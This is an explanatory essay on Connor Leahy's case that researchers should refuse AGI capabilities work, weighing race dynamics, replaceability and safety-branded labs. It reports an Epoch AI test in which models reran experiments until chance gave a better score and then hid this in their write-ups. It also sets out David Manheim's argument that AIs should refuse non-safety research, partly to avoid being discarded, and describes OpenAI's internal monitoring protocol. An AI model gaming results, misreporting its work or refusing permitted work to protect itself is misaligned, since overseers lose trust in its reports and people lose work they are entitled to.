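# Connor Leahy's argument that researchers should refuse to work on AGI capabilities

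## Who Connor Leahy is and what he asks of researchers

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who campaigns to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work a human can do. He expects AGI to escape human control and kill everyone if companies build it the way they build AI today. He thinks no private company should try to build it, and that people who join a company that does are adding to the danger, even if the company presents itself as careful.

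The companies he means are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of their staff's work is capabilities work, which is research or engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer or better understood. For example, finding a way to train a stronger model on the same number of chips is capabilities work, while checking a finished model for signs of deception appears to be safety work.

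Leahy's pessimism starts from how engineers build AI systems, which he describes as "grown, not written". In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a podcast interview released on 22 November 2024, he compared them with an old corporate database, which has millions of lines of tangled code and thousands of settings that interact in ways nobody understands, and needs days of automated tests after every small change. Such a program is full of hidden faults, but its complexity eventually stops it from growing. A neural network has no readable code to test piece by piece, but it keeps getting stronger as engineers add data and chips. Leahy expects the faults to turn deadly once a system can do everything a person can do at a computer. He thinks it could then do AI research itself, run in millions of copies, and lead to something smarter than all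 of humanity within about six months.

### From EleutherAI to ControlAI

Leahy came to this position after several years of building language models. In 2019, while still a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, while OpenAI was withholding the full version. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, and give the result away. They released a large training dataset, The Pile, that December, and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B in March and June 2021. GPT-J-6B was then the largest open-source model of its type. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. A speaker biography, Imagination in Action's *Connor Leahy*, also lists a research job at the AI company Aleph Alpha that ended in 2021.

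In early 2022 he founded Conjecture in London with Black and Gabriel Alfour. EA Forum's *Conjecture* entry describes it as a for-profit company for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. Its funding came from technology investors, including Nat Friedman, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried.

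Conjecture's main idea was "cognitive emulation", which Leahy and Alfour presented in 2023 as a deliberately naive safety proposal. They wanted to build systems whose limits engineers could predict, so that users would know beforehand what a system could not do. Most alignment plans instead start with a very general and powerful system and then try to give it the right goals. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, describes cognitive emulation as a simpler step toward full alignment.

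Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised. He is now its US Executive Director, according to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* page. He lobbies for the group, which reports more than 100 briefings for members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and over 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI that would bind American companies, China and everyone else. It does not support moratoriums on data centres, arguing that they do not address the extinction risk.

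His public demands have grown over these years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By that autumn, around the first AI Safety Summit, he was pressing governments to impose a pause on AGI development. In the 2024 interview he said flatly that no private company should build AGI, and the current campaign asks for a global ban on superintelligence.

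That last version covers governments as well as companies, but it prohibits superintelligence and doesn't mention AGI. The omission hardly matters if Leahy is right that the two are only about six months apart. A researcher who expects a gap of decades, however, could sign up to the ban in good conscience and keep improving this year's models.

### *The Compendium*

The fullest written account of his views is *The Compendium* (2024), by Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that he had the idea and brought in the others, but probably did not contribute the most. He said the arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, mostly in technical language and for people who already shared many assumptions. He wanted the whole case in one place, for readers with no background. He also wanted to publish some criticisms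 of AI safety organisations that he thought other people had reasons not to voice.

One chapter sorts the people trying to build AGI into five overlapping groups. Utopists, among whom Leahy places Anthropic, believe they can use it to create a wonderful future. Large technology companies want power. Accelerationists regard all technology as good, a small group of zealots would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI, and opportunists want money. For anyone weighing a job offer, the chapter implies that a lab's good intentions do not exempt it from his argument. In the interview, Leahy called the utopists the biggest problem because a sufficiently beautiful goal can justify almost anything.

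The advice to readers is much milder than the diagnosis. It falls under the headings of civics, communication and coordination, and much of it is something anyone can do in an evening, such as talking to friends and family or posting about the risks. Soon after publication, a reader from the AI safety field asked whether a person should really quit a job at a prestigious company or a respected technical group to post opinions online and talk to relatives.

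One co-author conceded part of the point. He said the team had cut a closing section on how such small acts would add up to preventing extinction, because they could not make it clear enough in time. They had written the suggestions mainly for newcomers and hoped that more experienced people would get in touch. Speaking only for himself, he called it good and necessary, with caveats, for people to join government bodies. That is at least a proper job to move to. But an experienced engineer who believes the document's warning that the world may end will find little help in it with the hardest part, which is deciding what to do.

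### What he asked for in November 2024

Leahy said in the interview that neither Anthropic nor any other private corporation should be building AGI, at least for the foreseeable future. He does not claim to know that humanity should never build it. When the host, Gus Docker, asked him about that, he answered that he should not get to choose. He might have preferences about the future and would like a vote on it, but he thought that forcing one's own preference on everybody by building AGI first was evil or close to it. His objection to the labs is therefore partly about who has the authority to decide. On this view, even a lab that was right about the technology would have taken a decision that belonged to everyone.

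His most direct instructions are for the people who run the labs. He says a chief executive who feels trapped in a race should say so as loudly as possible to the government, the United Nations and every newspaper that will report it, and should win the support of unions or found a political party. He also makes an outright demand to refuse, though he phrases it as what he would do in the place of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Leahy said that he would not build AGI, and that he would instead go to the president, admit that he could not stop the race alone, and ask the government to stop everyone at once.

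Docker raised the usual defence, that someone less careful will build AGI if we do not. Leahy replied that people who reason this way are the ones who will get everyone killed: "You are the bad guy." He applied this to anyone working with an organisation that believes it must race, including ordinary employees. He did not mean that they were wicked or even irrational, since he thinks most bad things happen because of bad systems. He also remarked that people who cared enough about the risk would leave OpenAI or Anthropic, but he said this to explain why those who remain tend to be untroubled, and did not tell listeners to resign at that point.

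Leahy's premises are that no company ought to build AGI and that the frontier labs are building it. If both are true, capabilities staff at those labs are taking part in something that ought not to happen, which gives them a reason to resign. Whether that reason is decisive depends on whether somebody else would simply do the same work, and on whether a careful employee reduces the danger from inside by more than the work increases it. Leahy has answers to both questions, but a person could accept everything he says about companies and still reject those answers.

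It is also somewhat unclear whom the conclusion covers. "Refuse capabilities work" is a rule about tasks, but Leahy's harshest criticism is of people for belonging to an organisation. Taken literally, that criticism applies to a safety researcher at Anthropic as well as the engineer who trains the models, but not to a university scientist who invents and publishes a better training method.

His closing advice is very different in tone from what came before it. He said that people who hear about a danger this large feel they must drop everything and sacrifice their lives to it, which is usually a mistake because they burn out. Most useful work, he said, is boring. He mentioned a man who has got three meetings by emailing his local legislators a weekly summary of AI news, and said he would like two people in every US state to do the same. He advised listeners to explain the issue patiently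 to politicians and friends, to open an empty document and write down what they want the future to look like, and to spend an hour or two a week on all this. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI*, a public campaign page, takes the same tone, urging readers to raise awareness, contact their representatives and not give up.

Leahy's modest advice to the public is easier to reconcile with his severe demand on researchers than it first seems. The advice is about how much to take on, while a capabilities researcher has to decide what to stop doing. A researcher can leave a lab for an ordinary software job and then write to a senator on Sundays. The advice fits poorly with the view that resigning is heroic, but Leahy does not seem to hold that view.

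### Saying what one thinks

A year before the interview, Leahy and Alfour had made a different demand. They wanted people to be honest in public about their views on AGI, which does not require giving up a job. Their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* grew out of conversations with investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community. They wrote that too many of these people privately thought it would be great if AGI progress stopped, but hid that view in public for tactical reasons. Leahy and Alfour considered this dishonest, and also harmful because people cannot coordinate around an opinion that its holders conceal.

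Some readers protested that leaving something out is not lying. In a follow-up post, *on lies and liars*, one of the co-authors defended the charge and described an argument that had particularly annoyed him, that an omission cannot be a lie because the courtroom oath mentions "the whole truth" separately. The critics have a case, since people in many trades keep some opinions to themselves without deceiving anyone, but it is weaker when the person is advising a legislator. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute about policymakers in Washington who hear from safety advocates that AI could kill everybody, ask whether they should ban it, and are told "no". He wants both those who accept the building of AGI and those who oppose it to say so plainly, so that each side learns the other is not an ally.

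For a worried employee this is the least that Leahy asks. It is compatible with staying, at any rate until the employer objects.

### Where capabilities work begins, and his own record

Some work is clearly capabilities work, but other cases are hard to classify, and Leahy's own remarks add to them. He told Docker that "scaffolding", the ordinary software that engineers wrap around a model so that it can use tools and pursue long tasks, is roughly the difference between a chatbot and AGI. If so, a product engineer who never trains a model may be doing the most consequential capabilities work. Leahy also has doubts about some research meant to make AI better understood. In a 2023 talk at MIT, he argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, would by default probably be dangerous on balance. Yet LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists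 a scalable form of it among the themes of his own company.

This leads to the objection that Leahy has done what he condemns. EleutherAI trained large models and gave them away with the data, which is capabilities work by the plain definition. In doing so, a small group decided, without a vote, to release a technology that OpenAI had kept private. That looks a lot like the presumption that Leahy later called nearly evil.

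EleutherAI's releases can be defended in part, but they look like a mistake by the standard Leahy applied in 2024. EleutherAI was following the frontier. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while GPT-J had 6 billion and GPT-NeoX 20 billion, so neither made the most powerful AI any more powerful. Open models also gave researchers outside the labs something to study. But in 2024 Leahy said he would not be surprised if AGI came out of the open-source world, where people make wilder bets than a large company can. He even refused to name the open-source projects that had impressed him, apparently to avoid drawing attention to them. He could say that the releases were a mistake without weakening his present argument.

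Conjecture is easier to defend. It was a for-profit company developing AI, but cognitive emulation was meant to produce useful systems without building AGI, and Leahy's rule is about companies that build AGI. The list of investors is more awkward. Leahy told Docker that his money did not really depend on anyone, which left him free to criticise whomever he liked. But the investors included Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried, who ran the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the same interview, Leahy named FTX as part of the circle that wants to build AGI.

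Leahy may still be right about what researchers should do now, since a person can give good advice about a mistake he has made himself. But EleutherAI shows that a project's label is a poor guide to whether it will advance AI capabilities. The group's volunteers worked outside the frontier labs and had no shareholders to please, yet they still gave strangers stronger tools.

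## The argument from the race, and the reply that someone else would do the work

To the defence that someone less careful would build AGI anyway, Leahy answers with an account of the race, the competition among companies and states to build AGI before anyone else. He gave it in pieces during his 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Each company follows its local incentives. One that stops loses its place while the others carry on, so racing can be rational for each company taken alone.
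2. Each company that joins speeds up the rest.
3. People who care enough about the danger leave or never join, and people who care less take their places.
4. The opinions of those who remain are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the work is.
5. Every racer believes that others will build AGI anyway. Because they all act on this belief, it drives the race.
6. Nobody knows how to control AGI, so an AGI built in a hurry kills everyone, whoever builds it. Racing does not help even when others are racing.
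7. A company that understands this should stop, and should ask governments to stop everyone else.

Leahy mostly implies, rather than argues, that each new company speeds up the others. His evidence is a short history in which idealists running small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI started the race, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon then put their money behind them. By 2024, he said, some of the same circle were urging the US government to race as well. This history fits his claim but doesn't show how much any one company sped up the race. Google might have spent just as much on AI if Anthropic had never existed.

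### What the staff's opinions are worth

Leahy compared the people who run AI labs to the head of a big oil company. If that executive told him climate change was not much of a problem, Leahy would learn nothing from it, because someone who thought otherwise would not have the job. The same selection effect applies to a lab's staff, who tend to hold views compatible with working there because those who disagree leave or never join.

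Suppose that only people who put the risk of catastrophe below 10% will work at some lab. A survey of its staff would find nobody above 10%, even if the true risk were 50%. So an outsider should not be much reassured that the staff are calm. Leahy went too far, though, in calling the oil executive's opinion "invalid", because a lab researcher may have a technical reason for optimism, which should be answered regardless of who gives it.

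The same effect makes some testimony more valuable. When oil executives say that climate change is serious, people should take more notice than usual. The same goes for lab employees who call their own work dangerous, or who resign over it, as some did in 2026. Campaign groups select their staff too. ControlAI is unlikely to hire anyone who thinks superintelligence is safe, so the fact that Leahy's colleagues agree with him is not much evidence either.

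Leahy presents the selection effect as a fact about how the race works, but it is also a drawback of his advice. If the people who care most about the danger leave, those who care less will run the labs.

### China and the prisoner's dilemma

Leahy says the AGI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off when both betray than when neither does. Racing is supposed to be the betrayal. But Leahy argues that if China races to AGI, everyone dies, and if America then races too, everyone dies slightly sooner, so America gains nothing by racing.

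On these assumptions, a lab that wants to survive faces no dilemma, because holding back is better whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing causes a fatal disaster that would otherwise have been avoided, and if the rival races, joining in only makes the disaster come sooner. This is slightly at odds with Leahy's remark that every racer has an incentive to race. Either the incentive is something other than survival, such as money or influence in the years before the disaster, or the racers are wrong about their chances of controlling what they build. Leahy seems to believe that both are partly true.

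The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if each of two labs thinks that it could probably control an AGI and that the other could not. Each lab then expects to do better by racing, whatever the other does, though both might still prefer a halt. The usual way out of such a dilemma is an enforceable agreement, so Leahy's demand that governments stop everyone still holds even if he is wrong about the game. His view that a lab should stop before anyone else has agreed to is then much harder to defend.

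Docker pressed Leahy on China, saying he did not want the present Chinese government's philosophy to rule the world forever and thought this was at least a live argument for building AGI first. Leahy called it "live, but it's wrong". He thinks it would matter who built AGI if somebody knew how to make it safe, but that nobody does. He complained that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a long essay in favour of an American lead, had argued carefully that AGI was coming and then dealt with alignment by saying that we would muddle through. That is a bit unfair, since the essay gives alignment a chapter, but Leahy is right that the case for racing depends on that chapter. Someone who thinks a controlled AGI is quite likely, and who fears a permanent dictatorship about as much as extinction, has a real reason to care which country wins.

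Another part of his answer is that a lab would create danger by getting close to AGI even if it could control the AGI perfectly. In attacking the "entente" strategy, under which the United States would reach AGI ahead of China, Leahy compared it with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A perfect shield would have made Soviet weapons useless, which gave the Soviets a reason to attack before it was finished. Leahy expects something similar if China comes to believe that America is close to AGI and means to use it against the Chinese state.

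He also said that nobody wins an AGI race, just as nobody wins a nuclear war. This comparison is less useful. Scientists could argue that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the whole planet, including the attacker's country. The equivalent claim about AGI is that no one can control it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Leahy accused the strategy's backers, among them Anthropic, of deceiving the US government. His argument doesn't depend on this accusation, because people who honestly believed they could control AGI would recommend the same policy. He also said that many people in the race decide that stopping China is impossible, conclude that racing is the only option left, and so never look for a third option.

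### A race with numbers

An invented example shows how much the argument from the race depends on the odds. A rival company is racing towards AGI and has a 20% chance of controlling what it builds. A more careful lab would have a 50% chance of controlling its own AGI, and would win the race half the time if it joined. The table gives the chance that the winner can control what it builds.

| What the careful lab does | Rival's chance of control | Careful lab's chance | Overall chance |
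|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| Joins, and the race goes no faster | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Joins, and haste costs each side 20 points | 0% | 30% | 15% |

Joining looks excellent in the second row, where the 35% is the average of 20% and 50%. In the third row, the two companies have less time for safety work because each fears the other, and the world would have been better off if the careful lab had stayed out of the race. The break-even point is a loss of 15 points for each company.

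That threshold falls if the careful lab is unlikely to win. If it had only a one in ten chance of winning, joining would raise the overall chance from 20% to 23%, and a three-point loss would cancel the gain. A small lab that joins late and hurries everyone else is therefore hard to defend, even if its intentions are good.

Leahy would reject the numbers. If both companies have almost no chance of control, the careful lab can add almost nothing by joining, and any haste would only do harm. He might also object that the table leaves out the possibility of a general halt. If the lab gave the world a 19% chance of stopping the race by staying out and campaigning, and would lose that chance by joining, then staying out would be as good as the best version of joining.

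Nobody has measured any of these quantities. A defender of Anthropic and a supporter of Leahy could agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks careful people would succeed in controlling AGI half the time and the other thinks they almost never would.

### One refusal and a hundred

The example treats a lab as a single player, but Leahy is addressing individual researchers, who can each refuse only their own work. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers, each responsible for 0.1% of its output. If one refuses and the lab hires a replacement who is 90% as productive, the lab loses a tenth of that 0.1%, or 0.01% of its output. If progress were proportional to output, a year's work would finish about fifty minutes late.

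A hundred refusals on the same terms would slow the lab by 1%, or between three and four days a year. But a hundred vacancies are harder to fill than one. If willing candidates become scarcer and the replacements are only 70% as good, the slowdown rises to 3%, or about eleven days. Each refusal then slows the lab three times as much as it would have alone. People who work out the effect of their own resignation while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed will miss this.

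In practice, researchers don't all contribute equally. If someone who did 5% of a lab's useful work left and the replacement was 90% as productive, the lab would still lose half a per cent of its useful work. Hiring the replacement from a rival leaves the rival short of a researcher, whereas hiring a physicist from a university adds a researcher to the race. The calculation also assumes that the person who refuses doesn't take the same job at another lab.

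Still, eleven days will not save anyone, so refusal can matter much only if it does something besides reduce output, such as persuading other people or forcing an employer to negotiate.

Resigning could also do harm. A reader who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% made this case in reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post that begs lab employees to resign. The reader argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities work and would care far less about the danger, so it would be better for worried staff to stay until many of them could press for a pause together. This argument uses Leahy's own point about who fills the gap to reach the opposite conclusion.

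The post's writer then suggested that researchers strike to demand that labs drop capabilities research in favour of alignment. The reader thought that strikers would lose their jobs, though a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The writer replied that firing a group of expensive researchers would look terrible in the press, and recommended a union. The reader liked the idea but feared that a union would put salaries ahead of survival.

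A strike makes more sense than scattered resignations. The employer loses many people at once, before it can replace them, and the strikers can offer to return if it meets their terms. But the staff most likely to strike over AI risk probably work at the most careful lab. In the invented race, a strike that took the careful lab out would lower the chance of control from 35% to 20% if haste has no effect on that chance, but raise it from 15% to 20% if haste reduces it by 20 points. Strikers at one company therefore need to know how much haste reduces the chance of control. A strike across all the leading companies would avoid this problem, at least until a company or country without strikers caught up.

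### Doing wrong because another would

Another reply does not depend on how much difference a refusal would make. If a job is wrong, the fact that someone else would do it does not make it acceptable. A getaway driver in a burglary is still responsible even if other drivers were free that night.

In a 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George badly needs work and can have a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

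This is hard to apply to AI because most of the case against capabilities work is about risk. George thinks weapons research is wrong because of what the weapons are for. Making a language model more efficient is harmless in itself, and the objection is that it makes a catastrophe more likely. If an engineer's refusal doesn't change that risk, it is harder to say what wrong the refusal avoids.

Leahy can reply with his objection that a company building AGI makes a decision that belongs to everyone, which holds whatever the odds of disaster. On this view, anyone who helps the company is taking part in a wrong, even if someone else would otherwise do the work. His remark "You are the bad guy" makes most sense read this way, though he did not state the view as a principle. The objection gives an employee a reason to leave, but no reason to expect that leaving will make the world safer.

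### Whether AI is becoming the replacement

So far the replacement has been another person, but that may soon change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's chart of these horizons with tasks that take people much longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the leading models' horizon doubled every four months on the original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

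The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Ordinary company work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026) reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's.

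Models are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a capabilities researcher's whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and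 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played this down. Newer models that already knew of the human method came closer but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

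However, AI can weaken the effect of a refusal without replacing a whole researcher. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which Newsroom America summarises as a possible doubling of the pace. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts a roughly twofold speed-up from the extra labour. He thinks this refutes the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel out such gains, although the shortage could still become a constraint later.

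Suppose that AI did half the work in the hypothetical lab of 1,000 people. If 100 people refused to work and their replacements were 70% as productive, the lab's output would then fall by 1.5% instead of 3%. Judging from the METR and Epoch AI tests, the work left to people would include choosing what to try and noticing when a result is false. The few people who are good at that may be harder to replace than before, while an engineer who mainly writes code is becoming easier to replace every few months. Refusing would probably give either of them more bargaining power now than in two years.

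In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim extends the demand to the AI systems that could replace researchers who refuse. He argues that an AI system has little to gain from helping to build a more powerful one, because its company will discard it when the new one arrives and nobody can yet ensure that the new one will share its goals. He concludes that such systems should refuse any research that is not mainly about safety. He has doubts about his proposal because a company can retrain a model until it stops refusing, which it cannot do to an employee who has resigned.

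One reply to *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* mentions a tabletop exercise in which the AIs did refuse, because they did not expect to be able to control their successors. Another reply points out that an AI in this position could reason as the companies do, and continue the work because some other company's AI would do it anyway.

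## What safety-branded labs have done, and whether staff can change them

A worried researcher could accept everything Leahy says about the race and still join Anthropic in the hope of making it more careful. Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-branded lab, a frontier lab that presents safety as a main reason for its existence. Leahy thinks the ideals behind this branding make such a lab harder to stop.

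### Leahy's case against the idealists

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, blames the race to AGI on "ideologically motivated companies" that Big Tech now backs. It sorts those involved into five groups (utopists, Big Tech, accelerationists, zealots and opportunists) and says the utopists started the race. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the utopists include Dario Amodei, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He put Anthropic in this group because he thinks its people see themselves as the good guys and conclude that they must build AGI themselves. He called the zealots a small camp, though he counted Google's co-founder Larry Page among them.

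His interviewer, Gus Docker, asked whether it might be good for hard-headed commercial companies to push the idealists aside. Leahy partly agreed, calling Big Tech "more evil" but more predictable, and therefore easier to regulate. But a few minutes earlier he had called Big Tech the more dangerous of the two, and he thought the swap would help only if AGI were far off. His ranking is therefore less firm than his remark that utopists are "the biggest problem" suggests. He offered no evidence that Anthropic takes more risks with its models than Meta does.

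Leahy compared the labs to companies that sold cigarettes, asbestos and oil. He said the labs also avoid answering their critics and stall by asking for more studies and another committee, offering voluntary commitments, and trying to write the technical standards themselves. He allowed that one lab might be slightly better than another, as Shell might be slightly better than Exxon.

Leahy's main example was a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and supposed that Altman had jobs in mind. Leahy said Altman replied that he had indeed meant jobs, but Altman never said so. Altman was evasive and answered by talking about jobs, but he did not deny the danger. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the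 industry would cause significant harm to the world.

Senior people at AI labs now warn publicly about the dangers of AI, whereas tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The New Republic published a more critical view of such warnings under the title *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*.

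The comparison holds up better on lobbying. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and put action ahead of "policy perfection" rather than asking for another study. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told his followers at about the same time that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. Lehane's article is weak evidence against Leahy's claim that no corporation really wants regulation. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI backed a bill that could delay one of its own models.

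### The case for working inside

Defenders of influence from inside claim that careful employees make a lab safer than it would be without them. They can point to work that nobody outside a lab can do. Staff can test the most dangerous models, which the public has usually never seen, months before release. Staff also have the computing power to try a safety method at full scale.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such method. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A university could not pay for this and would not have the model to try it on.

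The same system gives employees some authority. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It matters whether the person making that decision thinks AI could kill everyone or doesn't take the subject seriously.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about the company as a whole. As Dubach summarises it, a lab that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier because less careful labs will otherwise set the standard. From there it can publish its safety practices, hire good researchers and speak to governments with authority, and rivals will copy what works, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

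The argument that less worried people would replace those who resign is also an argument for joining. In the comments on a forum post attacking safety jobs at the labs, one reader added that colleagues' beliefs gradually converge, so each worried person shifts the whole organisation a little. The reader even defended capabilities jobs, arguing that engineers may see projects that a company keeps from its safety department, and that managers can less easily dismiss a warning from an engineer than from someone whose job is to worry. If every worried researcher had quit years ago, the labs might now be disclosing fewer accidents.

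Statements by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, complicate both sides' arguments. In September 2026 he wrote that he believed the company was trying its best. He also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. So a senior employee can be blunt in public. But his department, whose job is to produce that plan, has not yet done so, even at a company that has given safety more prominence than most.

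### Safety research that helps the product

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, prompted that debate with a forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Ellen (2024) argued that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians, which Ellen calls safety-washing. An employer under competitive pressure can also tell its safety researchers to work on something else.

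The best-known example of safety research becoming a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed it largely as alignment research, and it later helped turn erratic text generators into ChatGPT. Christiano conceded in 2023 that it had probably sped up progress somewhat, but argued that holding such methods back would have led to a more abrupt jump later, once people noticed what the models could do.

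80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, replied to Ellen that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. In its guidance, it called the line between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy" and suggested that moving faster might keep less cautious projects out of the field. Ellen answered that employees at all three leading labs could say the same about one another, and asked whether OpenAI's haste with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. The objection is fair, because ChatGPT plainly made Google hurry.

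Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a charity known for doing good, was lending the labs its reputation by listing their jobs. The charity removed one listing after Ellen complained, for an engineering job that looked closer to capabilities work than the original advertisement did. Most of the others stayed, including jobs in product research and IT support, though the argument about careful staff is hard to apply to IT support.

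OpenAI's model Astra shows how hard it can be to tell whether safety work reduces risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, since it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, strengthened the protections, and then judged them good enough to release the model. The safety staff may have helped bring to market a model that OpenAI would otherwise have withheld, or they may have made everyone safer because OpenAI would otherwise have released it with weaker protections. A researcher's view of the job should depend heavily on which is more likely at that company.

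Ellen's post also prompted an argument about whistleblowing. Ellen asked why no worried employee had exposed a lab. The defender of lab jobs replied that current models were not yet dangerous enough to justify whistleblowing. Ellen thought waiting for proof of extreme danger would leave no margin for error. Some staff have since spoken publicly about the danger, several of them while resigning.

### Two promises that did not hold

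In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The promised amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. Even so, people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised amount. By then the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it.

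This counts against the claim that safety researchers can change a lab from inside. The team's leaders included Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board when OpenAI made the promise, so they were about as senior as safety researchers get. They won a public commitment to a specific figure but still could not get the company to honor it, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it.

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now relies more on publishing regular reports about the risks.

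The reasoning is coherent, and it matches the version of the invented race in which a careful lab improves the odds by joining. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it withdrew its promise to stop while other companies were pressing ahead, which is when such a promise matters most. Competition seems to have been the main cause, along with the lack of any law binding the other labs. Safety staff may well have agreed with the change, since a person who joined Anthropic to keep it at the frontier has a reason to oppose a rule that could make it fall behind. Giving such people more influence would not necessarily produce more pauses.

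Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, saw the same rivalry as a reason to leave. Axios reported that in September he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan came in a post supporting Coxon. Because Coxon blamed both companies, his accusation isn't evidence that Anthropic is the more dangerous of the two.

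### The pauses of 2026

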